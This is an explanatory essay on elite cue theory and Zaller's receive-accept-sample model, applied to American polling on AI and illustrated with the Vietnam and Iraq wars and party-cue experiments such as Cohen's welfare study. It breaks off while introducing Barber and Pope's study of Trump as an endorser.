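# Elite Cues and Public Opinion on AI

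## What an elite cue is, and two explanations of public concern about AI

Elite cue theory holds that on complicated political issues, most people adopt the position of leaders, parties or experts they already trust rather than working out their own. Political scientists developed the theory by studying wars, taxes, race and elections, mostly with American data, and they still disagree about how widely it applies. Artificial intelligence is a natural subject for testing it because most Americans have an opinion about AI but very few have studied it.

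Pew Research Center, in *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. Of those surveyed, 63% said too quickly, 2% said too slowly, 19% said about the right pace, and 16% were not sure. In an AP-NORC poll from September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

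To judge the pace of a technology, people need to know roughly what it could do last year, what it can do now and how well anyone controls it. Most have had little occasion to find out. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that in the same February survey, 48% had heard or read a lot about AI and another 48% only a little. About half never use a chatbot. When Pew asked which technology first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. These questions don't test knowledge directly, since a person can hear a lot about AI and learn little, but the answers make it unlikely that most of the 63% formed their opinion by studying AI.

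### The terms

In this literature, an *elite* is anyone whose public statements reach many people, such as politicians, officials, journalists, experts, executives and religious leaders. On AI, the president, the head of an AI laboratory and a computer scientist who appears on the evening news are all elites. An engineer who knows more about AI than any of them but talks only to colleagues is not.

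An *elite cue* is a signal of where a known person or group stands on an issue. People can adopt that position without weighing the issue themselves. The Los Angeles Times reports that President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he is concerned that China would gain an advantage. A listener could check or dispute that reason, but the cue is only Trump's opposition to a slowdown, which may be enough to persuade a listener who trusts him. Because Trump leads a party, this is also a *party cue*. For Democrats it is an *out-party cue*, meaning a cue from a party they oppose, and it may push them toward the opposite position. Leaders of the companies that build the most advanced models have called for a slowdown, so Americans are hearing conflicting cues.

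Whether someone accepts a cue depends partly on their *predispositions*, meaning their stable values, interests and party loyalties. Someone who has long distrusted big corporations will more readily believe a warning about AI companies, and someone who dislikes regulation will more readily believe that rules would give China the lead in AI. Predispositions can exist before any leader talks about AI. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in which people's beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to match existing political divides in North America.

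*Political awareness* is how much a person follows and understands politics. Researchers usually measure it with factual questions, since people are poor judges of their own attentiveness. *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005), for instance, bases its index of Canadian voters' awareness partly on what each voter knew about local candidates and campaign issues. On AI, a suitable question might be whether a person knows that Trump opposes a slowdown. Political awareness differs from familiarity with the technology, since a student may use ChatGPT every day without knowing where either party stands on AI.

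*Salience* is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. A voter can tell a pollster that AI is advancing too quickly but not consider it when she votes, because prices or immigration matter more to her. The 63% measures which way opinion leans, not how salient AI is to those people.

### Where the theory came from

The theory started from a finding in a 1964 essay by the political scientist Philip Converse, who examined surveys that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two consecutive surveys, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Party loyalty was far steadier than opinion on any policy. Answers were least stable on the roles of government and private business in fields like housing and electric power. Those answers almost perfectly fitted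 a model with two groups: less than 20% of people, whose view never changed, and everyone else, who answered as if at random.

Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion on questions that politicians had fought over for years. But people who brought up a subject unprompted, and evidently cared about it, gave much steadier answers on it. He called such groups issue publics, and they hardly overlapped. Someone who followed race policy, for example, might ignore foreign aid.

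Some of Pew's 63% are presumably answering at random, as Converse described, and might answer differently next year without having really changed their minds. But random answers would be spread more evenly than 63% to 2%, so something must also be tilting people's answers in one direction.

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller proposed that the tilt comes from elites. He argued that people rarely have fixed attitudes on specific issues and instead put an answer together on the spot from whatever ideas come to mind first, many of which reach them from leaders through the news media (his receive-accept-sample model sets out the steps). The book's second chapter, *Information, predispositions, and opinion*, opens with the claim that "every opinion is a marriage of information and predisposition". The predisposition is the citizen's own, but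 most of the information comes from other people, since in a large society people depend on strangers for nearly everything they know about the wider world. That seems at least as true of AI as of foreign wars, since hardly anyone has watched a laboratory test a model for dangerous behaviour.

Twenty years later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) still thought the core of the model was sound and the evidence that leaders influence opinion was stronger than ever. But he conceded that the book had neglected opinions that leaders cannot easily shape, such as hatred of taxes or fear of communism, and that politicians often choose their positions by guessing what voters will want. If they do, some of what looks like leaders shaping public opinion is leaders anticipating it, and an account of AI opinion has to allow for that.

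### Two explanations, and a mixture of them

One explanation of public concern about AI is that people adopted it from elites. Researchers, executives and politicians warned about AI, journalists reported the warnings, and people who had never thought much about the subject picked up both the worry and the name of whoever voiced it. Such concern should fade soon after the warnings stop, or if trusted leaders begin to dismiss them.

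The other explanation is that public concern came from sources other than elites, and elites then responded to it. People may have seen what AI did at their own workplace, disliked a chatbot, or already distrusted technology companies. One truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press mentioned self-driving trucks and *The Terminator*. On this account, a senator who denounces AI companies has noticed that the public is concerned and is using that concern.

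The two explanations are harder to separate than they seem, because people learn so much of what they know about AI from journalists, who are themselves elites. If every news item counted as a cue, no evidence could count against the first explanation, so testing it requires a narrower definition. When readers learn from a report that a firm has replaced its call-centre staff with software, they learn a fact and can draw their own conclusions. The report is a cue only if they learn from it where someone they recognise stands.

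Nor does history settle in advance which explanation to favour. Hochschild (2012), in *Should the Mass Public Follow Elite Opinion?*, collected American cases in which elites were reasonably united, and she found both outcomes. The Surgeon General began reporting on the harms of smoking in 1964, and between 1960 and 1990 the share of the public that linked smoking to cancer went from about half to nearly everyone. On global warming the public did not follow. The share who told Gallup that its effects had already begun fell from 61% in 2008 to 49% in 2011, while scientists' warnings grew stronger. (Hochschild allows that in cases like this elite opinion may have been too divided for people to follow.)

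A mixed case may well be the most plausible of the three. People could have a general unease about AI that leaders did little to create, but not know whether the remedy is a licensing agency, a liability law or nothing at all. They would then turn to leaders they trust for an answer. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development that manages the risks and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters agreed very little on who should do the regulating. These results roughly fit the mixed case but don't prove it, since voters might disagree about who should regulate because they have taken different cues, or because they have had no cues and are guessing.

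### Four observations that would tell them apart

Timing is the simplest evidence to check, because borrowed concern should rise after prominent warnings, while concern with other origins can rise before them. The check is easier when a warning has a clear date. Colin Powell, then US Secretary of State, made the case against Iraq at the United Nations on 5 February 2003, and Hochschild notes that support for an invasion jumped just afterwards in three separate series of polls. There have been few such clear-cut moments for AI. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults. To argue that the cooling was borrowed, one would have to identify something elites began saying shortly before it and explain why young adults responded more strongly than older ones. Even if a warning came before the change in opinion,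 it may not have caused it, since a politician who expects opinion to turn may speak before it does.

A second way to tell the explanations apart is to check whether partisans diverge after their leaders do. The usual measure is the *partisan gap*, the difference in percentage points between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to the same question. If people take their views of AI from party leaders, the gap should stay small while those leaders agree or keep quiet, and widen after they split. If concern comes from experience at work, a Democratic and a Republican paralegal should be about equally worried, whatever party leaders say. In the mixed case, the gap would open on policy questions, but Democrats and Republicans would still share a general unease about AI.

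A widening gap can also arise because people change parties and keep their opinions. Zaller describes what Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels found about abortion by following the same Americans from 1982 to 1997. The correlation between party and abortion attitudes rose from .07 to .22, and among the best-informed from .04 to .36. Abortion opinions were almost as stable over those years as party loyalty, and Achen and Bartels concluded that women, who on average knew and cared more about the issue, had disproportionately changed party to suit their views. From the correlations alone, it would look as if people had adopted their party's position. Few people would probably leave a party over AI today, so this explanation matters less for now, but it would matter if the issue became more important.

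To follow a cue, a person has to hear it and know whose it is, so the effect should be largest among the politically aware. Zaller predicts that the most aware citizens reflect the consensus most strongly when elites agree and split furthest when elites split along party lines, in a passage quoted in a guide for policy advocates by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank. If concern about AI came from people's jobs, political awareness should make much less difference.

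Zaller's best evidence comes from American liberals' views of the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more favourable to the war because the pro-war message was more prominent, while highly informed liberals turned against it in response to the first antiwar cues. If liberals had simply been reasoning from their values, it is hard to see why the two groups would have moved in opposite directions at the same time.

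The prediction does not always hold. Dobrzynska and Blais tested it on the 1988 Canadian election, which was fought almost entirely over a free trade agreement with the United States. Of the most aware third of voters, 65% knew where the parties stood, compared with 30% of the least aware third. But among the voters who knew, the highly aware were no more likely than the rest to form an opinion of the agreement that matched their predispositions. Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that when a campaign focuses so heavily on one issue, anyone who hears the parties' messages can connect them to their own values. If so, awareness should make the most difference to opinion on AI while party positions are still obscure, and less once everyone has heard them. One conference paper on one election is weak evidence against the theory, but Dobrzynska and Blais cite an earlier study of thirteen cases with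 broadly similar results.

The last and probably most telling test is what happens when a leader reverses position. The arguments about AI would be the same before and after, so if followers changed their views too, the cue would be the most likely reason. If their concern came from elsewhere, their views should stay the same. Reversals are rare, so researchers look for near equivalents. Zaller reproduces one from the political scientist Michael Tesler, on whether the federal budget deficit was a very important problem. In December 2007, when George W. Bush was running a deficit, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think so. In December 2011, when Barack Obama was running one, Republicans were the more likely to think so, and the switch was sharpest among the well informed. The change was in how much people thought the issue mattered, which suggests that leaders can influence an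 issue's salience as well as people's positions on it. But some partisans may just have trusted their own president with public money, and Zaller notes that the data contain no direct evidence of what anyone had heard from a leader.

### Why a single poll cannot decide

All four observations involve either change over time or a comparison between groups who heard different things. A headline figure from one week in February shows neither, so the 63% is consistent with Americans having adopted their concern from elites, formed it on their own, or done some of both.

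Breaking one poll down by party and by awareness gives only limited evidence of cue taking. Zaller shows that in 2008 well-informed Democrats and Republicans were far apart on taxes, Iraq, abortion, health insurance and handguns, but he says cue taking is only one of several causes that could produce this pattern. Perhaps the best-informed people in each party thought the issues through for themselves and reached similar conclusions because they started from similar values.

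A single survey can make a temporary gap between the parties look like a lasting difference in how they think about government and technology. In February 2026, Pew found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Two years earlier, the figures were 54% for Democrats and 70% for Republicans. The government had changed hands in between, and a good part of the swing may have reflected views of the president and had little to do with AI.

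Pew also asked about AI companies, and that explanation applies less readily there. In 2024 the parties were nearly equal, with 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats lacking confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026 the figures were 53% and 65%. We would expect the gap to grow like this, from one point to twelve in two years, if people were taking their opinions from leaders, but Democrats could also have watched what the companies did and drawn their own conclusions. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to ask the same people the same questions over several years, measure their political awareness, and have a dated record of what leaders were saying. An experiment that shows a cue to some people and withholds it from others is quicker and avoids the problem of whether leaders or the public moved first, but it can establish only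 that a cue can move opinion on AI, not that one did.

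## How a leader's message becomes a survey answer

A senator's warning about AI affects a poll only if people hear it, believe it, and happen to have it in mind when the pollster calls. The receive-accept-sample model takes its name from these three steps. It is more specific than the claim that people follow leaders, because it predicts which people will change their minds.

### The four axioms

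The model rests on four axioms, which Magazinnik, in *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, a set of MIT lecture slides, reproduces in Zaller's wording.

According to the *reception axiom*, the more a person engages with an issue, the more likely she is to encounter and understand political messages about it. Receiving a message requires understanding it, so if she hears a senator attack "preemption" but doesn't know that the word means a federal law that would stop states from making their own AI rules, she hasn't received the message.

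Under the *resistance axiom*, people who receive a message tend to reject it if it conflicts with their predispositions, but only if they know enough to see the conflict. Suppose a conservative who dislikes regulation hears someone propose licensing AI developers. She will probably reject the idea if she knows that the speaker is a Democrat and that licensing would mean a new federal agency, but if she knows neither, it may sound sensible. Zaller accepts that people can think for themselves about politics, but doubts that they do it often enough to matter in a model of public opinion.

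Whatever a person accepts becomes a *consideration*, a reason for leaning one way or the other. The considerations she has thought about most recently come to mind fastest (the *accessibility axiom*), and she answers a survey question by averaging the ones in her mind at that moment (the *response axiom*). Zaller gives the example of a man who likes government services but hates paying for them. Around 15 April, when federal income tax is due, he tells a pollster that services should be cut. A few months later, just after a news report about teacher layoffs, he may say the opposite.

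In the model, the chance of a liberal answer is $L/(L+C)$, where $L$ and $C$ are the numbers of liberal and conservative considerations available to a person. The same formula works for worry and hope about AI. Someone with three worrying considerations and one hopeful one will say that AI is advancing too quickly about three times in four. If they then take in two more hopeful stories, the chance falls to one half, although they haven't changed their mind and may not notice any difference.

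If people do answer like this, they should often contradict themselves. The National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, asked the same Americans in 1990 and 1992 to rate on a seven-point scale whether government should provide more services or fewer. According to Zaller, 22% picked the same point both times and another 32% stayed on the same side or near the middle. Of the rest, 17% moved three points or more, 21% had an opinion in only one of the two interviews, and 7% had none in either. The best informed people gave much steadier answers than the least informed.

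Some of this instability may come from the question itself, since hardly anyone knows whether they are a 3 or a 4 on government services. The political scientist Paul Goren corrected statistically for this measurement error and found that poorly informed people connected their values to policies about as well as well-informed people did. That would make awareness less important than the model requires. Zaller objects that the correction removes too much, because it also treats the answers of people who are torn as errors. The answers alone can't show how much of the inconsistency is measurement error and how much is ambivalence.

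### The formula and a worked example

Reception and resistance combine into a single formula, which Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, takes from Zaller's book:

$$P(\text{change}) = P(\text{reception}) \times P(\text{acceptance} \mid \text{reception})$$

The chance that a message changes someone's opinion is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once they have received it. More politically aware people are more likely to receive a message, but they are less likely to accept one that conflicts with their views, because they can recognize the conflict.

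The numbers in this table are illustrative and don't come from a survey. They describe one message, such as a call to slow AI down, and two groups of people. The message conflicts with the predispositions of opponents and fits those of sympathisers.

| | Low awareness | Middle awareness | High awareness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of receiving the message | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Chance that an opponent accepts it | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
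| Chance that a sympathiser accepts it | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Chance that an opponent changes opinion | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Chance that a sympathiser changes opinion | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.77 |

Opponents with low awareness would believe the message but rarely hear it, while those with high awareness nearly always hear it and nearly always reject it. Opponents in the middle hear it half the time and accept it half the time they hear it, which makes them the easiest to persuade. An opponent's chance of being persuaded therefore rises and then falls as awareness increases. A researcher who compared only the best and worst informed opponents would miss this pattern and conclude that awareness made no difference.

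Sympathisers have no reason to resist the message, so their chance of changing depends only on whether they hear it. That chance rises steadily with awareness, and the gap between the two groups grows from zero at low awareness to 0.19 at middle awareness and 0.67 at the highest level.

The hump moves if the message gets more coverage. If heavy coverage raises the chances of reception to 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99, from least to most aware, the opponents' chances of changing are 0.70, 0.48 and 0.12, so the least aware move most. In the model, who is most persuadable therefore depends on how much coverage the message gets.

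In the model, people who know little about politics are easy to persuade but hard to reach. This helps reconcile two claims that seem to conflict. One is that cues work best on politically aware people. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a paper on attitudes to immigration, cites earlier work by Gilens and Murakawa for the other, that cues are more likely to be effective when an issue is complex or when people know little about politics. An experiment that shows a cue to every participant removes differences in reception, so it can make inattentive people look more responsive than they would be in ordinary life.

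### When elites agree and when they split

Partisans resist a message only if they have some sign that it comes from the other side. When Republican and Democratic leaders say the same thing, they have no such sign, so even well-informed partisans accept the message at the sympathisers' rate. Members of both parties then follow the bottom row of the table, and the most aware members of each party move furthest, in the same direction. Caughey (2013) calls this the mainstream effect in *Public Opinion*, a lecture at MIT.

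*The mainstream and polarization effects* (Zaller, 1992) opens with a case from the summer of 1971, when President Nixon announced wage and price controls on television, a major departure from his administration's policy. Commentators across the political spectrum praised the decision. A Columbia University survey of political activists was under way at the time, and support for controls among Republican activists rose from 37% to 82% virtually overnight. In Gallup's surveys of the whole public, support rose by about 10 percentage points over the following weeks.

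The comparison fits the model, since activists follow politics much more closely than most people, but the two groups also differ in other ways that could affect the result. The public included Democrats, and Democratic activists at least had already tended to favour controls, so many people had less room to increase their support. Activists may also be more loyal to their president than ordinary Republicans. Still, it is hard to explain the 45-point jump as 45% of Republican activists rethinking the economics of price controls in the same week.

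When leaders divide by party, they send two messages, and each party's supporters are sympathetic to one and opposed to the other. If the same illustrative numbers apply to both messages, a highly aware person has a 0.77 chance of moving toward her own side's position and a 0.11 chance of moving toward the other side's. For a person with low awareness, both chances are 0.11, so they cancel. The result is therefore a polarization pattern, in which the parties end up furthest apart among the people who know most about politics and barely differ among those who know least.

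Adam Berinsky, a political scientist who studies opinion on war, has revised this part of the account. In Caughey's summary, people can oppose a leader's position without first hearing other leaders oppose it. Democrats who knew that George W. Bush wanted a war in Iraq could decide where they stood from that alone. If Berinsky is right, a president can polarize the public on an issue even when the other party's leaders say nothing about it.

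### The Vietnam War

Zaller says he made full use of the version with two opposing messages in only one case, Vietnam. In August 1964 American elites were almost as united as they ever are. The Senate voted 88 to 2 for the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which authorised military force, and nobody in the House voted against it. As expected, support for the war followed the mainstream pattern that year, rising with awareness among both hawks (people generally more inclined to favour military force) and doves (those less inclined). By 1970 elites had divided, and aware hawks and doves had moved far apart in their support for the war.

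The crossover came in between, in 1966, when moderately informed liberals moved toward the war and highly informed ones moved against it. The illustrative numbers can reproduce this pattern. Suppose the pro-war message reaches liberals of low, moderate and high awareness with chances of 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88, and they accept it at the opponents' rates. A much quieter antiwar message reaches them with chances of only 0.02, 0.10 and 0.50, and they accept it at a rate of 0.88. The chance of moving toward the war minus the chance of moving against it, a rough measure of the net effect, is then +0.09, +0.16 and −0.33. Only the highly aware hear the antiwar message often enough for it to outweigh the pro-war one.

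Zaller reports the same crossover in support for Gary Hart and Walter Mondale in the 1984 Democratic primaries, and among voters who defected to the other party's incumbent in congressional elections.

The evidence on timing is limited, though. Enns points out that the Vietnam analysis uses four surveys taken at two-year intervals. They can show that highly informed liberals changed their views between 1964 and 1966, but not whether they did so before or after any particular politician spoke against the war.

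### What the patterns predict for AI

Elites have probably come closest to uniting on AI in the 2025 fight over a moratorium on state AI laws. A provision in a federal bill would have denied states that passed such laws access to $500 million in federal funding. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that officials from both parties, including 17 Republican governors, opposed the provision and that the Senate removed it 99 to 1.

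If people took their view of the moratorium from leaders, opposition should have been strongest among those in both parties who follow politics closely, and weak or haphazard among those who ignore it. If opposition came from experience with AI, it should have depended on how much AI people had encountered, and whether they could name their senators should have made little difference.

The polling firm Verasight found that confirmed voters, especially those who vote in primaries, were more skeptical of AI and more supportive of oversight than non-voters. This loosely fits the mainstream pattern, since primary voters generally follow politics more closely than non-voters. But they also tend to be older, and older people may be wary of AI for reasons unrelated to politicians.

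When elites are divided, the model predicts a wide gap between attentive Democrats and attentive Republicans, and hardly any gap between inattentive ones. Cooperation with other countries would be a good issue for testing this. In a May poll reported by Fox News (2026), voters largely agreed that AI needed regulation, but six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. If party cues produced that split, it should nearly disappear among people who can't say where Trump stands on AI and be considerably wider among people who can. Pollsters could check this by adding two or three factual questions to such a poll.

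Leaders of the same party can also disagree, as the Republican governors did with the moratorium's supporters. Such quiet dissent should affect attentive Republicans first, as the early antiwar message first affected attentive liberals.

Warnings from AI executives fit the model less neatly. An attentive Republican has a partisan reason to doubt a Democratic senator, but the head of an AI laboratory has no obvious party label. Under the resistance axiom, neither Democrats nor Republicans then have a reason to reject the executives' warnings. If those warnings are an important source of concern, attentive members of both parties should have become more worried over the same period. That should change once Trump publicly disagrees with the executives, because attentive Republicans then have a reason to resist.

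### Does awareness measure what people heard?

All of these predictions concern who received which message, but researchers almost never observe that, so they use political awareness as a substitute. To measure awareness in his analysis of opinion before the Iraq War, Zaller combined answers to factual questions, years of education, and the interviewer's impression of how well informed each person was.

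This substitute may be worse for AI than for war. The reception axiom is about engagement with a particular issue, while the measures are about politics in general. A programmer who ignores elections may follow AI executives' public statements closely and still fail a quiz about Congress. If AI has an issue public, in Converse's sense, many of its members could be like this programmer, and a survey would record them as unaware.

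Enns raises a more basic objection. He argues that opinion changes with the proportion of messages on each side, not the number a person receives. Suppose 20 messages in the news favour a policy and 10 oppose it. A person who receives nine-tenths of them gets 18 favourable messages and 9 opposing ones, while a person who receives one-tenth gets 2 and 1. Both receive two favourable messages for every opposing one, so their opinions should move in the same direction at the same time.

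He tested this on Vietnam with a question Gallup asked 41 times between 1965 and 1975, about whether people approved of how the president was handling the war. Approval among people with some college education and people with only elementary schooling rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.87. Under the receive-accept-sample model, the least informed should have lagged, perhaps by as much as two years. The model also predicts that the best-informed partisans would move apart between 1965 and 1968, but approval among college-educated Democrats and Republicans moved together in that period, with a correlation of 0.84.

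I think this is a problem for the model, but a less serious one than the correlations suggest. Education is a rough stand-in for awareness, as Enns acknowledges. Two groups' answers can also be highly correlated while staying 30 points apart. The question is about the president as much as the war, so someone who supported the war but wanted heavier bombing could disapprove of Lyndon Johnson's handling of it. And the main break in the parallel came when Nixon replaced Johnson and Republicans' answers shifted, as one would expect if people were taking cues from their party.

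Even so, the objection weakens one test of where concern about AI came from. If attentive and inattentive Americans hear the same balance of good and bad news about AI, their concern could rise at the same rate even if all of that concern came from elites. A strong relation between awareness and concern would still be evidence of cue taking, but the lack of one would be only weak evidence against it.

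### Are journalists only messengers?

Zaller begins his book by counting journalists among the elites who shape opinion. The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman complains that by the end, Zaller treats them as messengers who carry politicians' cues to the public. Friedman argues that reporters choose what to cover and how to interpret it, and that a report's content can persuade people regardless of which party it helps.

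Friedman applies this to the Vietnam case. Zaller's surveys show only that informed liberals turned against the war sometime within a two-year window. Friedman notes that for those years Zaller's book names just one politician's cue against the war, the Senate hearings that J. William Fulbright held in 1966. By then there had been hundreds of teach-ins at American universities, and in August 1965 CBS had broadcast Morley Safer's report of US Marines burning a Vietnamese village. Well-informed liberals may have reacted to the burning of the village rather than to a senator's cue.

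Stanley Feldman, Leonie Huddy and George Marcus make a similar argument about the Iraq War in *Limits of Elite Influence on Public Opinion*. Some highly informed Republicans resisted the war even though a Republican president and nearly all Republicans in Congress supported it. The three suggest that these people had absorbed press reports that cast doubt on the administration's case and drawn their own conclusions.

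Zaller replies that news might well be a third stream of messages alongside the two parties' messages, but he doubts that it has much effect. Most Republicans kept supporting the war in 2003 and 2004, after it was clear that the administration's justification was factually wrong. He also shows that the model can fit the Republican doubters if he adds age, sex and views on immigration as further sources of resistance. But he admits that with a single survey the model can fit so many patterns that fitting one means little: "It isn't doing any real explanation, but it isn't suffering damage either."

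His point about 2003 and 2004 is good, but it shows only that news has little effect on people whose party leaders say the opposite. For most of the time Americans have been hearing about AI, party leaders gave them no clear instructions. News reports about deepfakes or layoffs had much less to compete with than reports about Iraqi weapons did, so Friedman's criticism is probably stronger for AI than for either war.

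### Where do predispositions come from?

The model takes predispositions as given. It predicts that a dove will resist a pro-war message if she recognises it as one, but it doesn't explain why she is a dove. Friedman suspects that schools, entertainment and the news itself do much to shape predispositions, in which case some apparent resistance to messages is the result of earlier messages.

He also suspects that the Vietnam analysis partly measured the wrong thing. It sorted people into hawks and doves with questions such as whether military strength or negotiation is the better way to keep the peace. By the response axiom, a person who had just heard bad news about Vietnam might favour negotiation for that reason alone, and the survey would record her as a dove who opposed the war. Zaller found the same patterns when he identified liberals by how warmly they rated political groups, so the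 objection isn't fatal. But he conceded in the book that he had no direct evidence that cues, rather than something else, made people resist.

It isn't obvious which predispositions matter for opinions on AI. A conservative may favour free enterprise but distrust Silicon Valley, and a liberal may want both tighter rules for corporations and faster medical research. Until a leader ties AI to one of these values, the model doesn't predict which one will shape opinion. A researcher can therefore explain a poll after the fact, crediting free enterprise if Republicans are relaxed about AI or distrust of Silicon Valley if they are worried. To test the model, she would have to say which predisposition she expected to matter before looking at the poll.

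## How far cues move opinion in experiments

Surveys seldom record who heard which leader say what, but in an experiment the researcher decides. To find out whether party backing changes opinion on a federal licence for AI developers, say, she gives every participant the same description of the licence and tells half of them, picked at random, that Republican leaders support it. Only chance separates the two halves, so any sizeable difference in their average support should come from the endorsement. That difference is the *cue effect*:

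$$\text{cue effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{cue}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{no cue}}$$

If 52% of Republicans who see the endorsement support the licence, and 40% of those who don't, the cue effect is 12 percentage points. (These figures are invented, as are all the others below about an AI licence.)

The measured effect of a cue depends on the comparison group. Some researchers compare people who learn that their own party backs a policy with people who learn that the other party does, without including a group that hears no cue. If the first cue raises support by 12 points and the second lowers it by 10, this design gives an effect of 22 points, while comparing the first cue with no cue gives 12. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who compared them directly would think that one experiment had found nearly twice as much influence as the other.

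### Party against policy

The most famous large effects come from *Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003), in which the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave students an invented newspaper report about a state welfare proposal. In the generous version, a family with one child received almost $800 a month, full medical insurance, help with housing and day care, and two years of college tuition. In the stringent version, the family received $250 a month and partial medical insurance, and permanently lost both after a year and a half. Both versions were more extreme than any real programme in the country. Students also read either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the proposal, or the reverse.

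Cohen recruited students with strong party loyalties and strong feelings about welfare, and 72 of them remained in the analysis. They rated the proposal from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour), with these averages:

| Party in favour | Version | Liberal students | Conservative students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | Generous | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Democrats | Stringent | 5.70 | 3.00 |
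| Republicans | Generous | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Republicans | Stringent | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals rated a harsh programme backed by Democrats almost two points higher than a lavish one backed by Republicans. Across both versions of the programme, support from their own party raised the average rating from 3.15 to 5.46 among liberals and from 2.69 to 5.49 among conservatives.

Those gaps are between ratings under two opposing cues. In a second experiment, with 54 liberal students, Cohen added groups who learned nothing about the parties' positions. These groups rated the generous version 4.75 and the stringent one 3.31, a difference of 1.44 points. Democratic support raised the stringent version's rating by 1.69 points to 5.00, and Republican support lowered the generous version's by 1.55 points to 3.20. Each cue therefore changed ratings about as much as the difference between the two programmes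 did, even though both programmes were more extreme than any real one.

That is a very large effect, but it doesn't quite support Cohen's claim that students with party information gave the policy's content no weight. Content could have had its full 1.44-point effect and the students would still have preferred the stringent version, because the two cues together had a larger effect. The first experiment is better evidence for his claim, since content made no detectable difference to which side liked the proposal. But that experiment had only about nine students in each of its eight groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

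Cohen ran a third experiment, with 31 conservatives who saw both versions side by side, to check whether students stopped reading once they saw the party's position. The students with party information said they had read just as closely as the others, listed about as many thoughts (6.5 against 7.5) and remembered about as many details (9.8 against 10.1). They still preferred the generous version when Republicans backed it, while the others preferred the stringent one.

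Cohen argues that a party's endorsement changes what people take the policy to be. A Republican would associate job training with people learning skills if he heard that his party supported it, but with money given away if he heard that Democrats did. The third experiment did not support this idea, since the balance of positive and negative thoughts was the same with and without party information. In a fourth, however, the endorsement changed both the facts that participants assumed about the policy and the moral values they saw in it. A licence for AI developers is at least as open to interpretation, and the same person might see it as a safeguard against dangerous models or a favour to the biggest companies, depending on who proposed it.

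The students also played down their party's influence. Asked what had shaped their opinion, they rated the influence of the proposal's details at 5.71 out of 7 and that of the typical Democrat's or Republican's beliefs at 3.25. Embarrassment doesn't seem to explain this, because students in a later version gave much the same account even though they sealed their answers in unmarked envelopes. So the reasons people give reporters or pollsters for worrying about AI are weak evidence of where the worry came from. Those reasons may be right, but people would probably leave out a party leader's influence if there had been any.

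In the main experiments, the report quoted politicians from both parties, so students got arguments along with the parties' positions. In the later version, Cohen also gave 29 liberals the generous proposal without quotations. Those who learned nothing about the parties rated it 5.20, and those who learned that Democrats opposed it rated it 4.07. This 1.13-point effect is the closest of Cohen's figures to the effect of a party's position alone. It is smaller than the effects in the second experiment, but with so few students, that difference may be due to chance.

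Ordinary adults in larger samples also respond to party positions, though less strongly. In a 2009 experiment on a hypothetical military intervention in South Korea, Adam Berinsky gave 4,019 American adults different versions of the parties' positions. When both parties supported the intervention, public support was 12% to 22% higher than when both opposed it. Changing the reasons for intervening and the likely casualties moved support by 5% to 12%.

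### When people know what the policy does

John Bullock, a political scientist, doubted that people ignore content when they have it. In two experiments he published in 2011, participants read about proposed changes to health care for the poor and about where each party's legislators stood. The details of the proposals affected opinion at least as much as the party cues did, and the cues didn't stop people from thinking about the policy. Bullock's and Cohen's results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Compared with students who heard nothing, Cohen's cues and policy details also had effects of about the same size.

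Bullock qualified his finding by noting that people outside experiments rarely know even a little about a policy. The effect of learning more is easiest to see when a policy's politics aren't obvious. In a summary published by LSE (2019), researchers described asking Americans about a choice between sales taxes and income taxes. Democrats would follow their party to either side until the researchers told them that sales taxes are regressive, meaning they take a larger share of a poor person's income than of a rich person's. After that, the party had much less freedom to choose a side without losing its supporters. On another policy, where the liberal and conservative positions were already clear, party cues had less influence to begin with.

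Many political scientists think of a party cue as a shortcut that saves people from studying a policy. If so, people should rely on it less when they have more information or think harder. Earlier results had been mixed, so Tappin and Mckay (2026) tested the two separately in two large experiments, reported in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*. Information about the policy weakened the cues' effect, but effortful thinking alone did not. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports that urging participants to think harder about politics made no measurable difference.

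This fits Cohen's third experiment, in which students read carefully and followed their party anyway. A person who is told to think hard about AI regulation, but doesn't know what a licence would require or whom it would cover, knows little about the proposal except what she has heard about its supporters, so her party's position may be the most useful information she has. If she learned that the licence applied only to a handful of companies, she could judge it against her own values.

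### Trump as the endorser

Cohen invented the positions he attributed to the parties. Barber and Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, could use real positions because Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative ones on the same issues. They could truthfully tell some participants that Trump held the liberal view and others that he held the conservative one, while a third group heard nothing about him. A conservative who cared mainly about the policy should have ignored or resisted the liberal cue.

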